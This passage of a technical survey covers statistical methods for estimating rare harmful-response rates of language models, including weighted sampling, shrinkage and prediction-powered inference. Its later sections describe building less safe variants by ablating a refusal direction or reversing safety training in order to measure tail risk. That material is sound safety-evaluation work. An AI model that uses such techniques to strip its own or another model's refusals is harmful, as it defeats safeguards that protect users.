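In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use estimates of the grader's errors to choose how to mix active selection with uniform sampling, and they allow for those estimates being wrong. When they estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate using a poorly trained predictor, active selection did worse than uniform sampling, and their method did better than both. In large samples, their method is never worse than uniform sampling if the error estimates are good enough. For rare harm, those estimates depend on examples of harmful responses that the grader missed, and a developer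 may have very few. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) also describe active selection as brittle when uncertainty estimates are noisy, and they learn a smoother selection rule from data.

How much active selection appears to help depends on what it is compared with. In Liu and colleagues' tests, their adaptation of the robust method beat the version that sampled uniformly for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, but it beat proportional sampling from ten score groups for only four.

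Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine the two approaches by giving each stratum a share of labels proportional to its size and favouring likely errors within it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they estimated the error rate of a classifier that was wrong about 1% of the time. With 100 labels, their method was as precise as random sampling with about 900. On a small breast-cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did no better than random sampling, while the combination was about 1.65 times as efficient. The 1% error rate on MNIST is still 50 times the harm rate in the running example.

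### Pinterest's daily measurements

Dobi and colleagues describe a version of this design that Pinterest has run every day for more than a year. For each item that users saw that day, existing safety models supply a risk score, and the item's sampling weight is

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε).

The probability of drawing an item is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly the system favours widely seen and risky items. If both are zero, every item is equally likely to be drawn. The small constant ε ensures that low-scoring items can still be drawn.

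A language model labels the sampled items using a policy description that experts have reviewed. The system then divides each item's views by its probability of being sampled and calculates what share of the weighted views went to violating items. Less accurate risk scores should widen the interval without biasing the estimate. When Pinterest updates the scoring model, it checks that estimates from the old and new scores agree within sampling error.

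Adding the risk score to sampling by views multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. The system still needs far more labels than the developer in the running example can afford to collect from people. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's average rate. Dobi and colleagues keep the rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how the design performs at a particular level of rarity.

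Before launching a measurement, Pinterest tests the language model on a set of items that policy experts have labelled. After launch, it sends a random subsample of each day's items to people and repeats the test on refreshed expert-labelled sets. The model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within about 0.5% of theirs.

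Weighted sampling removes the bias that comes from choosing risky items, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. When the true rate is low, false flags inflate the estimate, as they do in a raw count. Dobi and colleagues describe the Rogan–Gladen correction as an option, but to keep the main measurement simple they leave it out and monitor the labelling model's error rates instead. They also report that, in many policy areas, labelling quality and changes in the mix of topics cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does.

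### Where selective grading fails

A single grade can change the estimate a lot when it carries a large weight. If people grade every flagged response and 820 others, wrongly grading one of the 820 as harmful adds 122 per 100,000 to the estimate, six times the true rate. A second person should check any harmful grade that carries such a weight. Pinterest keeps its sampled items partly so that people can investigate when a few heavily weighted ones move the day's figure.

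In *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models that use tools, one person graded 83 Portuguese responses from four groups based on the automated grader's verdict. These grades were then weighted to represent 16,822 responses. The estimated harmful share was 82.5% (95% interval 69.4% to 92.9%), compared with 94.8% from the automated grader alone. The interval is wide because a few disagreements between the person and the automated grader carried large weights.

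The effective sample size, a common summary of how uneven the weights are, can mislead when harm is rare. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and Pinterest shows it on its dashboards along with the interval width. Judged by its standard error, the design that grades every flag is as precise as about 8,200 uniformly sampled grades. Its effective sample size is only about 820, which wrongly suggests that its 2,000 grades give less precision than 2,000 uniformly sampled ones. The discrepancy arises because the effective sample size does not take into account that most of the harmful responses have small weights.

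The automated grader may also miss one kind of harm entirely. Suppose the model produces another 100 harmful responses in a language the grader handles poorly, and it flags none of them. The true rate is now 30 per 100,000. With 820 grades spread over the unflagged responses, the developer has only an 8% chance of finding any of these 100, and will usually still report 18. The method remains unbiased because the rare sample that includes one gives a very high estimate, but the estimate in a typical month is too low. The developer can set aside grades for that language, but only if they suspect the problem. If the model wrote 20,000 responses in it, 400 grades would give an 87% chance of finding at least one of the harmful ones.

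The probability that a user reports a harmful response is unknown, so weighting cannot turn user reports into an estimate of the harm rate. Thirty confirmed reports could mean 100 harmful responses if users report 30% of them, or 3,000 if they report 1%. Grading only responses above a score threshold causes a similar problem, because responses below the threshold have no chance of selection. The developer can still use reports by treating the reported responses as a stratum and having people grade all of them, plus a random sample of the rest.

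## Pulling a sparse human estimate toward the automated one

Most of the methods so far keep the estimate unbiased and accept the variance that comes with few human grades. Shrinkage accepts some bias to reduce that variance. The developer moves the human estimate toward the automated one, which has almost no variance but includes the automated grader's bias. This greatly reduces the error if the bias is small compared with the noise in the human grades. But a developer whose human graders find no harmful responses among 2,000 knows very little about how large the bias is.

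### The best weight

The shrinkage estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × human rate + (1 − w) × automated rate.

Let b be the bias of the automated rate and v the variance of the human rate. The automated rate's own variance is negligible, so

mean squared error = w² × v + (1 − w)² × b².

The first term is the remaining noise from the human grades, and the second is the bias that the automated rate brings in. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wv = (1 − w)b², and so

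w = b² / (b² + v).

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, derive the same weight for many estimates at once, with b² replaced by its average.

In the running example, 2,000 uniform human grades have a standard error of 32 per 100,000, and the raw automated rate of 118 is too high by 98. The best weight on the human rate is 0.91, which reduces the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) only from 32 to 30. If the automated rate were off by 10 instead, the best weight would be 0.09 and the typical error would fall to about 10. The last column of the table shows the result of assuming a bias of 10 regardless of the true bias. All errors are per 100,000.

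| True bias of the automated rate | Best weight on the human rate | Typical error with the best weight | Typical error with a weight of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.91 | 30 | 89 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 22 | 29 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 3 | 4 |

Even with the best weight, the mean squared error is at least half the smaller of b² and v, so the typical error can be at most 29% lower than that of the better source alone. Most of the benefit comes from relying on the better source, and relying on the wrong one can nearly triple the error.

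### What 2,000 grades reveal about the bias

The obvious way to estimate the squared bias is to square the difference between the two rates and subtract the part that sampling noise explains:

estimated b² = (human rate − automated rate)² − v.

This formula is right on average, but Li and Ignatiadis point out that a single estimation problem supplies only one such value, which is too noisy to use. Suppose the true rate is 20 per 100,000, the automated rate is 30, and the developer knows v. The true squared bias is 100. If people find no harmful responses in 2,000, the formula gives −100, and if they find one, it gives −600. The average is right only because the occasional sample with two or more harmful responses gives 3,900 or more.

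In practice the developer has to estimate v as well, and this causes a worse problem. If the sample contains no harmful response, the estimated variance is zero, so the best-weight formula puts all the weight on a human rate of zero. With the example's grader and its raw rate of 118, the developer would get these results:

| Harmful responses among 2,000 | Chance | Estimated weight on the human rate | Estimate per 100,000 |
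|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.46 | 87 |
| 2 | 5% | 0 | 118 |

With two harmful responses, the human rate is 100, which is so close to 118 that the estimated squared bias is negative and the developer has to set it to zero. The rule therefore gives the human grades full weight when they include no harmful responses and no weight when they include two. Its typical error is about 45 per 100,000, compared with 32 for the human grades alone.

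### A prior centred on the automated rate

A Bayesian version avoids the zero variance by fixing the strength of the shrinkage in advance. The developer treats the automated rate F as if it came from m earlier human grades, or pseudo-grades, of which mF were harmful. In mathematical terms, the harm rate has a beta prior with parameters mF and m(1 − F). After people grade n responses and find k harmful ones, the posterior mean is

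estimate = (mF + k) / (m + n).

This is again a weighted average, in which the human rate has a weight of n/(n + m). The table shows the results for the example, using 2,000 human grades and the raw automated rate of 118.

| Pseudo-grades | Weight on the human rate | Estimate with no harmful response | With one | With two | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 32 |
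| 500 | 0.8 | 24 | 64 | 104 | 32 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 59 | 84 | 109 | 51 |
| 8,000 | 0.2 | 94 | 104 | 114 | 79 |

If the human graders find no harmful response, the estimate is 24, 59 or 94 per 100,000, depending on how strong a prior the developer chose. None of these priors reduces the typical error. But if the automated rate were 30 per 100,000 instead of 118, the strongest prior would cut the typical error from 32 to about 10.

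The best number of pseudo-grades is p(1 − p)/b², where p is the true harm rate and b is the automated rate's bias. That many uniform human grades would have a standard error equal to b. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000, an automated rate that is off by 98 per 100,000 carries as much information as about 208 human grades, while one that is off by 10 carries as much as 20,000. A developer who picks 8,000 pseudo-grades gives the prior a standard deviation of 38 per 100,000, which is a strong assumption that the true rate is probably within about 76 per 100,000 of the automated one. If that assumption is wrong, the 95% credible interval can exclude the true rate. With 8,000 pseudo-grades and no harmful response among the 2,000 that humans graded, the interval runs from about 44 to 163 per 100,000, which excludes the true rate of 20.

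Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, put the uncertainty elsewhere. For graders that give yes-or-no verdicts, they propose what they call a chain rule estimate:

estimate = (harm rate among flagged outputs × flagged share) + (harm rate among unflagged outputs × unflagged share).

The human grades supply the two harm rates, and the automated grades supply the two shares. Using the observed proportions directly is almost the same as using PPI++ with a weight estimated from the same sample. This fits the remark in *FAB-PPI* (Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) that Bayesian PPI performed about as well as ordinary PPI in experiments. *FAB-PPI* adds that the credible intervals from Bayesian PPI have no guaranteed coverage.

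Separate priors on the harm rates for flagged and unflagged responses are easier to defend than a prior on the overall rate, because a developer may know the grader's precision from earlier months. But a prior that looks neutral can greatly inflate the estimate. A uniform prior, which makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, acts like two extra grades, one of them harmful. If people grade 1,998 unflagged responses and find no harm, the posterior mean for that group is 1 in 2,000, or 50 per 100,000. If they also grade two flagged responses and find no harm, the same prior brings the overall estimate to about 79 per 100,000. Even the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a harmful case, gives 25 per 100,000 for the unflagged group alone.

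Uniform priors don't cause this problem when outcomes are common. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a model that combines human and automated grades of systems that look up documents before answering. The systems found the right documents between 15% and 66% of the time, so the two pseudo-grades from the prior made little difference.

### A prior on the grader's error

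Cortinovis and Caron place a prior centred at zero on the automated grader's average error, which is the quantity PPI subtracts. Their method, FAB-PPI (FAB stands for "frequentist, assisted by Bayes"), subtracts less than the measured error when that error could easily be noise. They compare a normal prior, whose standard deviation equals the standard error of the measured error, with the horseshoe prior, which has an infinitely tall spike at zero and heavy tails. Under the horseshoe prior, most errors are tiny but a few can be very large.

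The choice of prior matters when the automated grader is badly biased. With the normal prior, the estimate subtracts exactly half of the measured error however many grades people supply, so the bias never goes away. With the horseshoe prior, the method reverts to ordinary PPI once the measured error is many standard errors from zero. Cortinovis and Caron recommend the horseshoe for this reason.

FAB-PPI also gives confidence intervals that reach the stated coverage in large samples under either the normal or the horseshoe prior. The intervals are shorter than PPI's when the measured error is near zero and longer when it is moderate. On three real datasets with accurate predictions, covering protein structure, galaxies and deforestation, FAB-PPI had a lower mean squared error than PPI and shorter intervals with similar coverage. On a genetics dataset with heavily biased predictions, the horseshoe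 version matched PPI, while the normal version had much larger errors. In a regression on census data, both versions did worse than the alternatives when there were few labels, and only the horseshoe version caught up as the number of labels grew.

The running example resembles the census case. In the earlier sample with two false flags and no harmful response, plain PPI subtracts a measured error of 100 per 100,000 and gives 18. The normal prior subtracts 50 and gives 68, and the horseshoe prior subtracts about 43 and gives 75. Both priors subtract less because the measured error is only 1.4 times its standard error of 71, so they treat much of it as noise even though the actual bias is five times the true harm rate. With 50,000 uniform grades, the standard error would fall to 14, and the horseshoe would leave only about 4 of the 98 per 100,000 bias uncorrected.

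Adding FAB-PPI to PPI++ doesn't help if the human graders find no harmful responses. PPI++ then ignores the automated grades and reports almost no variance, so the horseshoe prior treats the difference of 118 between the two rates as well established, and the final estimate is almost exactly zero. FAB-PPI's coverage guarantee, like that of PPI++, holds only in large samples. *Anytime-valid, Bayes-assisted, Prediction-Powered Inference* extends the method to grades that arrive over time, with intervals that remain valid in large samples however often the developer checks them.

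### Borrowing across categories and models

Developers usually estimate more than one harm rate, and a large company may track dozens of harm categories across several models, with a human and an automated rate for each. Empirical Bayes methods use all these pairs of rates to estimate how far automated rates tend to be from human ones, and set the shrinkage for each category accordingly. Averaging across categories reduces the noise in the estimates of squared bias, but the average is only useful if the categories are similar enough.

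Estimating the typical bias takes many categories when harm is rare. In the earlier example with an automated rate of 30, if the squared bias is 100, an estimate of it from one category has a standard error of about 1,700. Averaging over 50 such categories reduces this to 240, which is enough to show that the typical bias is far below 98, whose square is 9,604, but not to distinguish a bias of 10 from one of 20. Reducing the standard error to 50 would take more than 1,100 categories.

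Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested empirical Bayes for estimating the accuracy of four small language models on individual topics in public question sets. Some topics contributed only about ten questions. For each topic, the researchers took a weighted average of the model's direct score and a prediction from a regression fitted to other topics. The weight on the direct score was A/(A + v), where A is the average estimated squared error of the regression, set to zero if negative.

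Across the multiple-choice datasets, the combined estimates had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the direct scores and 20% lower than the regression. Most of the information came from which model was answering and how confident it was, and the topic's description added little. On BIG-bench tasks that required an exact answer, however, the combined estimates had a mean squared error of 0.0016, 60% higher than the 0.0010 of the direct scores alone. The regression's was 0.0195.

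The combined estimates also had intervals about 20% narrower than the direct ones, and on most datasets these intervals contained the true value at least 90% of the time, against a target of 95%. Fogliato and colleagues averaged this coverage rate over all topics, and the average can be high even if the intervals nearly always miss for one topic. This is a serious weakness if that topic is a severe harm.

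### Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage

Li and Ignatiadis combine empirical Bayes with PPI in a method called Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage, or PAS. Applied to harm categories, it would first run PPI++ separately in each one. This gives an unbiased estimate for every category, with its own variance σ². The second stage moves each estimate toward the category's automated rate:

estimate = w × PPI++ estimate + (1 − w) × automated rate, with w = ω / (ω + σ²).

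This is the best-weight formula with ω in place of the squared bias. All categories share one ω, but a category with noisier human grades has a larger σ², so its estimate moves further toward its automated rate. An ω of zero gives the automated rates, and a very large ω gives the PPI++ estimates.

To choose ω without knowing the true rates, Li and Ignatiadis derive a formula that estimates the average squared error from the data. For each category it is

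(2w − 1)σ² + 2(1 − w)γ + (1 − w)² × (PPI++ estimate − automated rate)²,

and the method averages this over all categories. Here γ is the covariance between the PPI++ estimate and the automated rate, which share the same proxy labels. At w = 1 the formula reduces to σ², the variance of the unshrunk estimate. At w = 0 it gives the squared difference minus σ² plus 2γ, which is the earlier estimate of squared bias with an adjustment for the shared labels. Li and Ignatiadis prove that the formula is right on average for any ω. The program then tries many values of ω and keeps the one with the lowest estimated error.

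By the main theorem for PAS, as the number of categories grows, its average squared error becomes no larger than it would be with the best possible ω. PAS then does at least as well as both PPI++ and the automated rates alone when averaged over categories, though not necessarily in each one. This holds even with few human grades per category, but the categories must behave like independent draws from one population, and the proof treats the variances and covariances as known.

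They tested PAS on two public datasets. One task was to estimate the average star rating of each of 200 food products on Amazon, using two versions of the language model BERT to predict ratings from the reviews. The other was to estimate the share of spiral galaxies in each of 100 groups of telescope images. In both tasks, 20% of the items kept their true labels. The table gives mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000.

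| Estimate | Amazon, general model | Amazon, fine-tuned model | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels alone | 24.3 | 24.3 | 2.07 |
| Automated average | 41.3 | 3.9 | 7.20 |
| PPI++ | 10.6 | 6.3 | 1.03 |
| True labels shrunk toward the automated average | 16.0 | 3.8 | 1.52 |
| PAS | 8.5 | 3.3 | 0.89 |

PAS had the lowest error each time. Compared with PPI++, it reduced the mean squared error by 20%, 48% and 13%, with the largest gain where the predictions were most accurate. Running PPI++ first helped, since shrinking the plain average of the labels (fourth row) did much worse when the predictions were poor. But between 19% and 33% of the individual PAS estimates were further from the truth than estimates from the true labels alone.

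None of these experiments involves a rare outcome. Each food product had roughly 40 to 180 true labels, all of them informative, whereas 2,000 human grades of chatbot responses usually contain no harmful case. Li and Ignatiadis also restricted the Amazon test to the products with the most reviews, because very uneven variances could give shrinkage an unfair advantage. Variances are just as uneven across harm categories, because the variance of a human rate is roughly proportional to the rate, and the automated rates for GPT-5.4 in the first section ranged from 3.7 to 110.2 per 100,000.

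UniPAS, a variant of PAS for unknown variances, averages the estimated variances over all categories before calculating the shrinkage weights, so a category in which people found no harm no longer appears to have a perfectly precise human rate. However, a very rare category gets a variance that is too high, so its estimate moves too far toward its automated rate. UniPAS also uses one PPI++ weight for all categories. In the three tests, its mean squared error was 2% to 4% higher than PAS's.

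### The category where the grader is blind

Suppose a developer tracks 50 harm categories, each with 2,000 uniform human grades. In 49 of them, the true rate is 20 per 100,000 and the automated rate is 30. In the last, the true rate is 100, but the automated rate is 10 because the automated grader misses nearly all the harm. The results below come from applying the second stage of PAS directly to the human rates, with the ω that minimises the average squared error.

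| | Human grades alone | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error over all 50 categories | 33 | 16 |
| Typical error in the 49 ordinary categories | 32 | 10 |
| Typical error in the blind category | 71 | 87 |
| Average estimate in the blind category (true rate 100) | 100 | 13 |

The overall error halves, which helps someone who wants to know where harm is common or how total harm is changing. But the developer would report the most harmful category as the least harmful. The human grades for that category are evidence of the mistake, since they include two harmful responses on average, and a category with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would produce two or more in a sample of 2,000 less than 2% of the time. Shrinkage gives this evidence a weight of only 3%, because data from the other 49 categories indicate that the automated grader is usually accurate.

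This problem is worst for the categories that people worry about. Graders are more likely to miss new or unusual kinds of harm, and these least resemble the categories the method learns from. An average of squared errors also gives little weight to rare categories. An overestimate of 10 per 100,000 counts the same whether the true rate is 110 or 3.7 per 100,000, although in the second case the estimate is nearly four times the true rate.

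One protection is a limit on how far shrinkage can move an estimate. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed rules of this kind, known as limited translation, in the early 1970s. If the limit is one standard error and people find two harmful responses in the blind category, the estimate can fall from 100 to 29 but no further. A limit calculated from a sample with no harmful responses would prevent any shrinkage, because the estimated standard error is zero. Using a pooled variance, as in UniPAS, avoids this. The limit also stops large corrections to human estimates that are too high by chance, so it loses some of the gain from shrinkage in ordinary categories.

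The developer can also check whether the human grades alone rule out each shrunken estimate. Finding two harmful responses in 2,000 rules out, at the 95% level, any rate below about 18 per 100,000, so an estimate of 13 per 100,000 should prompt people to grade more responses in that category. In this example, the check would catch the problem 59% of the time. It fails when people find one harmful response or none, so a developer who suspects that the grader handles a category badly should leave that category out of the pool and report its human estimate separately.

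### Shrinking toward a corrected rate

In the running example, shrinkage fails mostly because the raw automated rate is such a poor target. The developer could correct it first, but the correction has a variance of its own. If the target has bias b and variance t, and is independent of the human rate, the best weight becomes

w = (b² + t) / (b² + t + v).

The Rogan–Gladen corrected rate, calibrated on a separate set of 2,000 outputs, has a standard error of 111. The best combination of the corrected rate and the human rate has a typical error of 30, the same as with the raw automated rate, but it uses twice as many human grades.

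Grading flagged responses improves the target with much less human effort. Suppose people graded 173 flagged responses last month and found that 15% were harmful. Multiplying this month's flagged share of 118 per 100,000 by 0.15 gives a target of 18 per 100,000. This is too low by 2, because the automated grader misses some harm, and it has a standard error of about 3. The best weight on 2,000 new uniform grades would be only about 1%, so the final estimate would be almost the same as the target. The uniform grades would then be useful mainly for detecting harm that the automated grader misses.

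Several models can also share a correction if the same grader overstates the harm rate by a similar amount for each. With 50 models and 2,000 uniform grades for each, the average difference between the automated and human rates has a standard error of about 4.5 per 100,000. The developer can subtract this average from every automated rate and shrink each model's human estimate toward the result. If the individual biases vary around the average by about 10 per 100,000, the typical error falls from 32 to roughly 10. Sharing one correction across harm categories is much harder to justify. The self-harm grader flagged only 3.7 replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.4, so it can't have overstated the rate by 98.

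A correction based on old grades can hide a real change. If a new model lowers the harm rate from 20 to 10 per 100,000, the automated grader flags 109 responses per 100,000 instead of 118, and its precision falls from 15% to 8%. A developer who keeps using last month's precision gets a target of about 17, down from 18. With a weight of 1% on the new human grades, the reported rate barely moves. To measure the improvement, people have to grade a fresh sample of the new model's flagged responses.

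## Estimating rates too low for ordinary sampling

Weighting and shrinkage make better use of responses a model has already written. They help little with a failure that occurs once in a million responses, because a month's traffic may contain one example or none. The developer can instead generate new responses from a deliberately less safe version of the model, in which the failure is common, and use them to calculate how often the real model would fail.

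### Weighting responses from a less safe variant

The calculation uses importance sampling, as when people grade more of the suspicious responses, but here the developer changes how responses are generated. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response. The developer can therefore calculate the real model's probability of producing any text, including text that the variant wrote.

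If a response x has probability p(x) under the real model and q(x) under the variant, its weight is p(x)/q(x), and

estimate = (1/n) × sum over harmful responses of p(x)/q(x),

where n is the number of responses drawn from the variant, including harmless ones. The estimate is unbiased if the variant can produce every harmful response that the real model can.

Suppose that, for one prompt, the real model writes a harmful response 20 times in 100,000, the variant does so 20% of the time, and each harmful response is exactly 1,000 times as likely under the variant. A batch of 2,000 responses from the variant then contains about 400 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.001. The weights sum to 0.4, and dividing by 2,000 gives the real model's rate of 20 per 100,000. The standard error is 0.9 per 100,000, compared with 32 per 100,000 for 2,000 responses from the real model. Ordinary sampling would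 need about 2.5 million responses to reach the same standard error.

### How a few large weights ruin the estimate

In practice, a variant doesn't make every harmful response more likely by the same factor. Suppose the real model complies openly in 10 of every 100,000 responses, and in another 10 it starts to refuse but reveals a dangerous detail. The variant complies openly 20% of the time but writes these leaky refusals only as often as the real model does. An open compliance then has a weight of 0.0005, and a leaky refusal has a weight of 1.

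| Leaky refusals among 2,000 responses | Chance | Typical estimate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 10 |
| 1 | 16% | 60 |
| 2 or more | 2% | 110 or more |

The estimate still averages 20 over many batches, but its standard error is 22. Most batches contain no leaky refusal, and the standard error calculated from such a batch is only about 0.4, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 11. The developer would then have 400 harmful examples and a narrow interval, but the estimate would be half the true rate.

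*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which builds its variant by perturbing the model's parameters, calls this problem under-coverage. If the variant wrote leaky refusals only once in 100,000 responses, each would have a weight of 10, and a single one would add 500 per 100,000 to the estimate. About 98% of batches would contain none. Drawing a tenth of the responses from the real model would cap every weight at 10, but 96% of batches would still contain no leaky refusals. If the variant never wrote them, the estimate would average 10 per 100,000, and the data would not reveal the error.

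Long responses make the weights more uneven. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under the variant than under the real model, the whole response is about 17,000 times as likely. Two harmful responses with similar content can therefore have very different weights. A good variant produces harmful responses often but otherwise matches the real model as closely as possible.

### Steering a model toward harm

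Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this approach on five open models, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They first showed that checking one response per request can miss harmful outputs. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely response to each request, an automated grader judged 1.6% harmful. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses per request, the grader judged at least one harmful for 74% of requests. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

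To build an unsafe variant, they averaged the model's internal activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusal. Removing part of that direction while the model writes makes it refuse less often, without any retraining. Removing more of it produces more harmful outputs but also makes the text less like the real model's, so the importance weights become more variable.

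Two adjustments keep the variant close to the real model. Mixing averages the two models' probabilities for each token. Switching uses the variant for the first part of a response and the real model for the rest, so the later tokens don't affect the weight. If the first ten tokens come from an equal mix and the rest from the real model, no response can have a weight above 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Angell and colleagues chose the amount of steering, mixing and switching in a pilot on 10% of the requests. They drew responses under random settings, weighted the harmful ones to reflect how likely the real model was to produce them, and picked the setting that made those weighted responses most likely. They then used that setting for every request. For all five models, it gave a lower mean squared error than the fixed steering strengths they tried.

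With 1,000 responses per request, most estimates agreed well with direct counts from 10,000 responses. The researchers report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than direct sampling, and that 500 responses were enough to estimate rates of around 10 per 100,000. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or invented facts when asked leading but harmless questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it improved accuracy most where the behaviour was rarest.

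The direct counts are a weak check on the lowest rates. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give a rate of 100 per 100,000, but the 95% interval runs from about 48 to 184. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harm. If the true rate is 1 per 100,000, 10,000 samples will contain no harmful responses 90% of the time, and otherwise will give an estimate at least ten times the true rate. Some importance-sampling estimates were far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, which no direct count could confirm.

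### Extrapolating from altered models

A developer can also measure the harm rate in several altered models and extrapolate the trend to the real one. Logit-path extrapolation creates the altered models by blending the real model's logits, the scores it converts into token probabilities, with those of a less safe variant. Once the harm rate is below about 50%, its logarithm often falls roughly linearly as the blend moves toward the real model.

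Suppose three evenly spaced blends have harm rates of 20%, 5% and 1.25%, and the real model is three steps further along. Continuing to divide by four at each step gives an estimate of about 20 per 100,000. If the rate actually fell by a factor of three at each remaining step, it would be about 46 per 100,000, and with a factor of five it would be 10. The method needs no large weights, but a slight bend in the line can make the estimate wrong by a factor of about two.

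An early test used Qwen 3 4B and a copy from which the refusal direction had been removed. The requests came from HarmBench, and the original model had refused each one 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify the requests that would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses. But the test scored only how well each method ranked the requests, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would have done equally well. Extrapolation also beat importance sampling, although that baseline drew its responses directly from the altered copy, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used.

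Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, test the accuracy of the estimated rates themselves. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, then reversed the effect of that training to make insecure code common again. For each possible next token, the altered model uses

log probability = log p(before) + α × [log p(before) − log p(after)] + constant,

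where "before" and "after" refer to the training, and the constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model and 0 gives the earlier one. Larger values go beyond the earlier model and usually produce more failures.

ALE looks for a value of α at which failures are common but the trend is still straight. It generates a small batch of outputs at each of several values and measures, without labels, how far they have moved from the earlier model's outputs. The researchers then label 1,024 outputs at the chosen value. In one test, the chosen α was 4.5, and 124 of the outputs failed.

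That single batch also supplies the slope of the trend. For each failing output, the two models' token probabilities show how quickly its log probability changes with α. Reichherzer and colleagues prove that the average of these changes over all possible failures, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly the slope of the log failure rate at that point. The sampled failures give an estimate of it, and so

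estimated rate = measured rate × exp(slope × change in α).

The trained model is at −1, which is 5.5 below 4.5, so an error of 0.1 in the slope would shift the estimate by a factor of about 1.7.

For 37 of 41 failure rates, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. The lowest of the 41 rates was a few in 100,000. The table also shows results for importance sampling on the same batch and on a batch chosen using a labelled pilot. The pilot used Angell and colleagues' selection rule, but not their steered models. For both error and spread, 1 is a perfect score.

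| Method | Median error, short expressions | Spread | Median error, whole functions | Spread | Outputs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE extrapolation | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 21,500 |
| Importance sampling, same batch | 1.35 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 6.25 | 21,500 |
| Importance sampling, labelled pilot | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 76,800 |

Importance sampling did best on short expressions, where each failure takes essentially one form. On whole functions, its typical error was similar to ALE's, but some estimates were far off. One function failed at a rate of 12 per 100,000 in direct sampling, but both versions of importance sampling estimated less than 0.2 per 100,000, and the upper limits of their 95% intervals were at most about 3% of the directly sampled rate. None of the failing programs in the direct sample had appeared in the altered model's batch. ALE's extrapolated estimate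 was about 16 per 100,000.

In a separate experiment, one output, a program, supplied 99.1% of an importance-sampling estimate at one value of α. At a higher α, the batch did not include that program, and the estimate was 283 times too low. But the median error across all the rates in that experiment was only 1.33.

ALE saves more on labelling than on generation. It drew about 69,000 labelled and unlabelled outputs, compared with about 77,000 for importance sampling with a pilot. It also beat logit-path extrapolation on 32 short-expression rates when both used 1,024 labels, with a median error of 1.35 compared with 2.11 for a line through four blends. These tests cover one model and short pieces of code, so they don't show how ALE would perform on open-ended conversation.

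### What the grader contributes

None of these methods corrects the grader's errors. If an automated grader decides which responses count as harmful, importance sampling estimates how often it would flag the real model's responses, including harmless ones flagged by mistake. The grader's false-positive rate under the real model therefore sets a floor on the estimate, however many responses the developer draws from the variant.

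In the first example, with 400 harmful responses among 2,000, the running example's grader would catch about 360 and wrongly flag one or two of the 1,600 harmless ones, so its precision would be above 99%. But harmless responses are less common under the variant than under the real model, so their average weight is 1.25, compared with 0.001 for harmful ones. Each false flag therefore adds about 62 per 100,000 to the estimate, while each true flag adds 0.05. Over many batches, the estimate averages 118 per 100,000, the same as the raw flag rate in ordinary traffic.

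People can remove this bias with relatively few grades. If they check the roughly 360 flagged responses, the estimate falls to 18 per 100,000 and omits only the harm that the grader missed. If they grade all 2,000, they find about 400 harmful responses, whereas grading 2,000 uniformly sampled responses from the real model would find 0.4 on average. Human false positives also limit how low a rate can be measured, so a second person should again check any harmful grade with a large weight.

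Reichherzer and colleagues describe a real case of such a floor. One coding task asked for a function that reads a file safely, and an automated test checked that it rejected a malicious file. Of 150,000 outputs sampled directly from two trained models, 13 failed the test. All 13 programs used the safe method but mishandled the resulting error. The models' measured rates of 8 and 10 per 100,000 were therefore no evidence of the unsafe reading the test was meant to detect.

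Extrapolation can give an estimate below the floor set by false flags, because it measures the trend where real failures far outnumber them. The direct count would then be higher than the extrapolated estimate, even if that estimate were right about real harm.

Grader errors also affect Angell and colleagues' finding about repeated sampling. With 10,000 responses to a request, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce at least one false flag 63% of the time. Their grader's false-positive rate on plain refusals must be lower than that, since it flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's responses to 82% of the requests. Responses that partly comply are harder to grade, and most of the StrongREJECT flags that people rechecked in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were wrong.

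### From fixed prompts to varied ones

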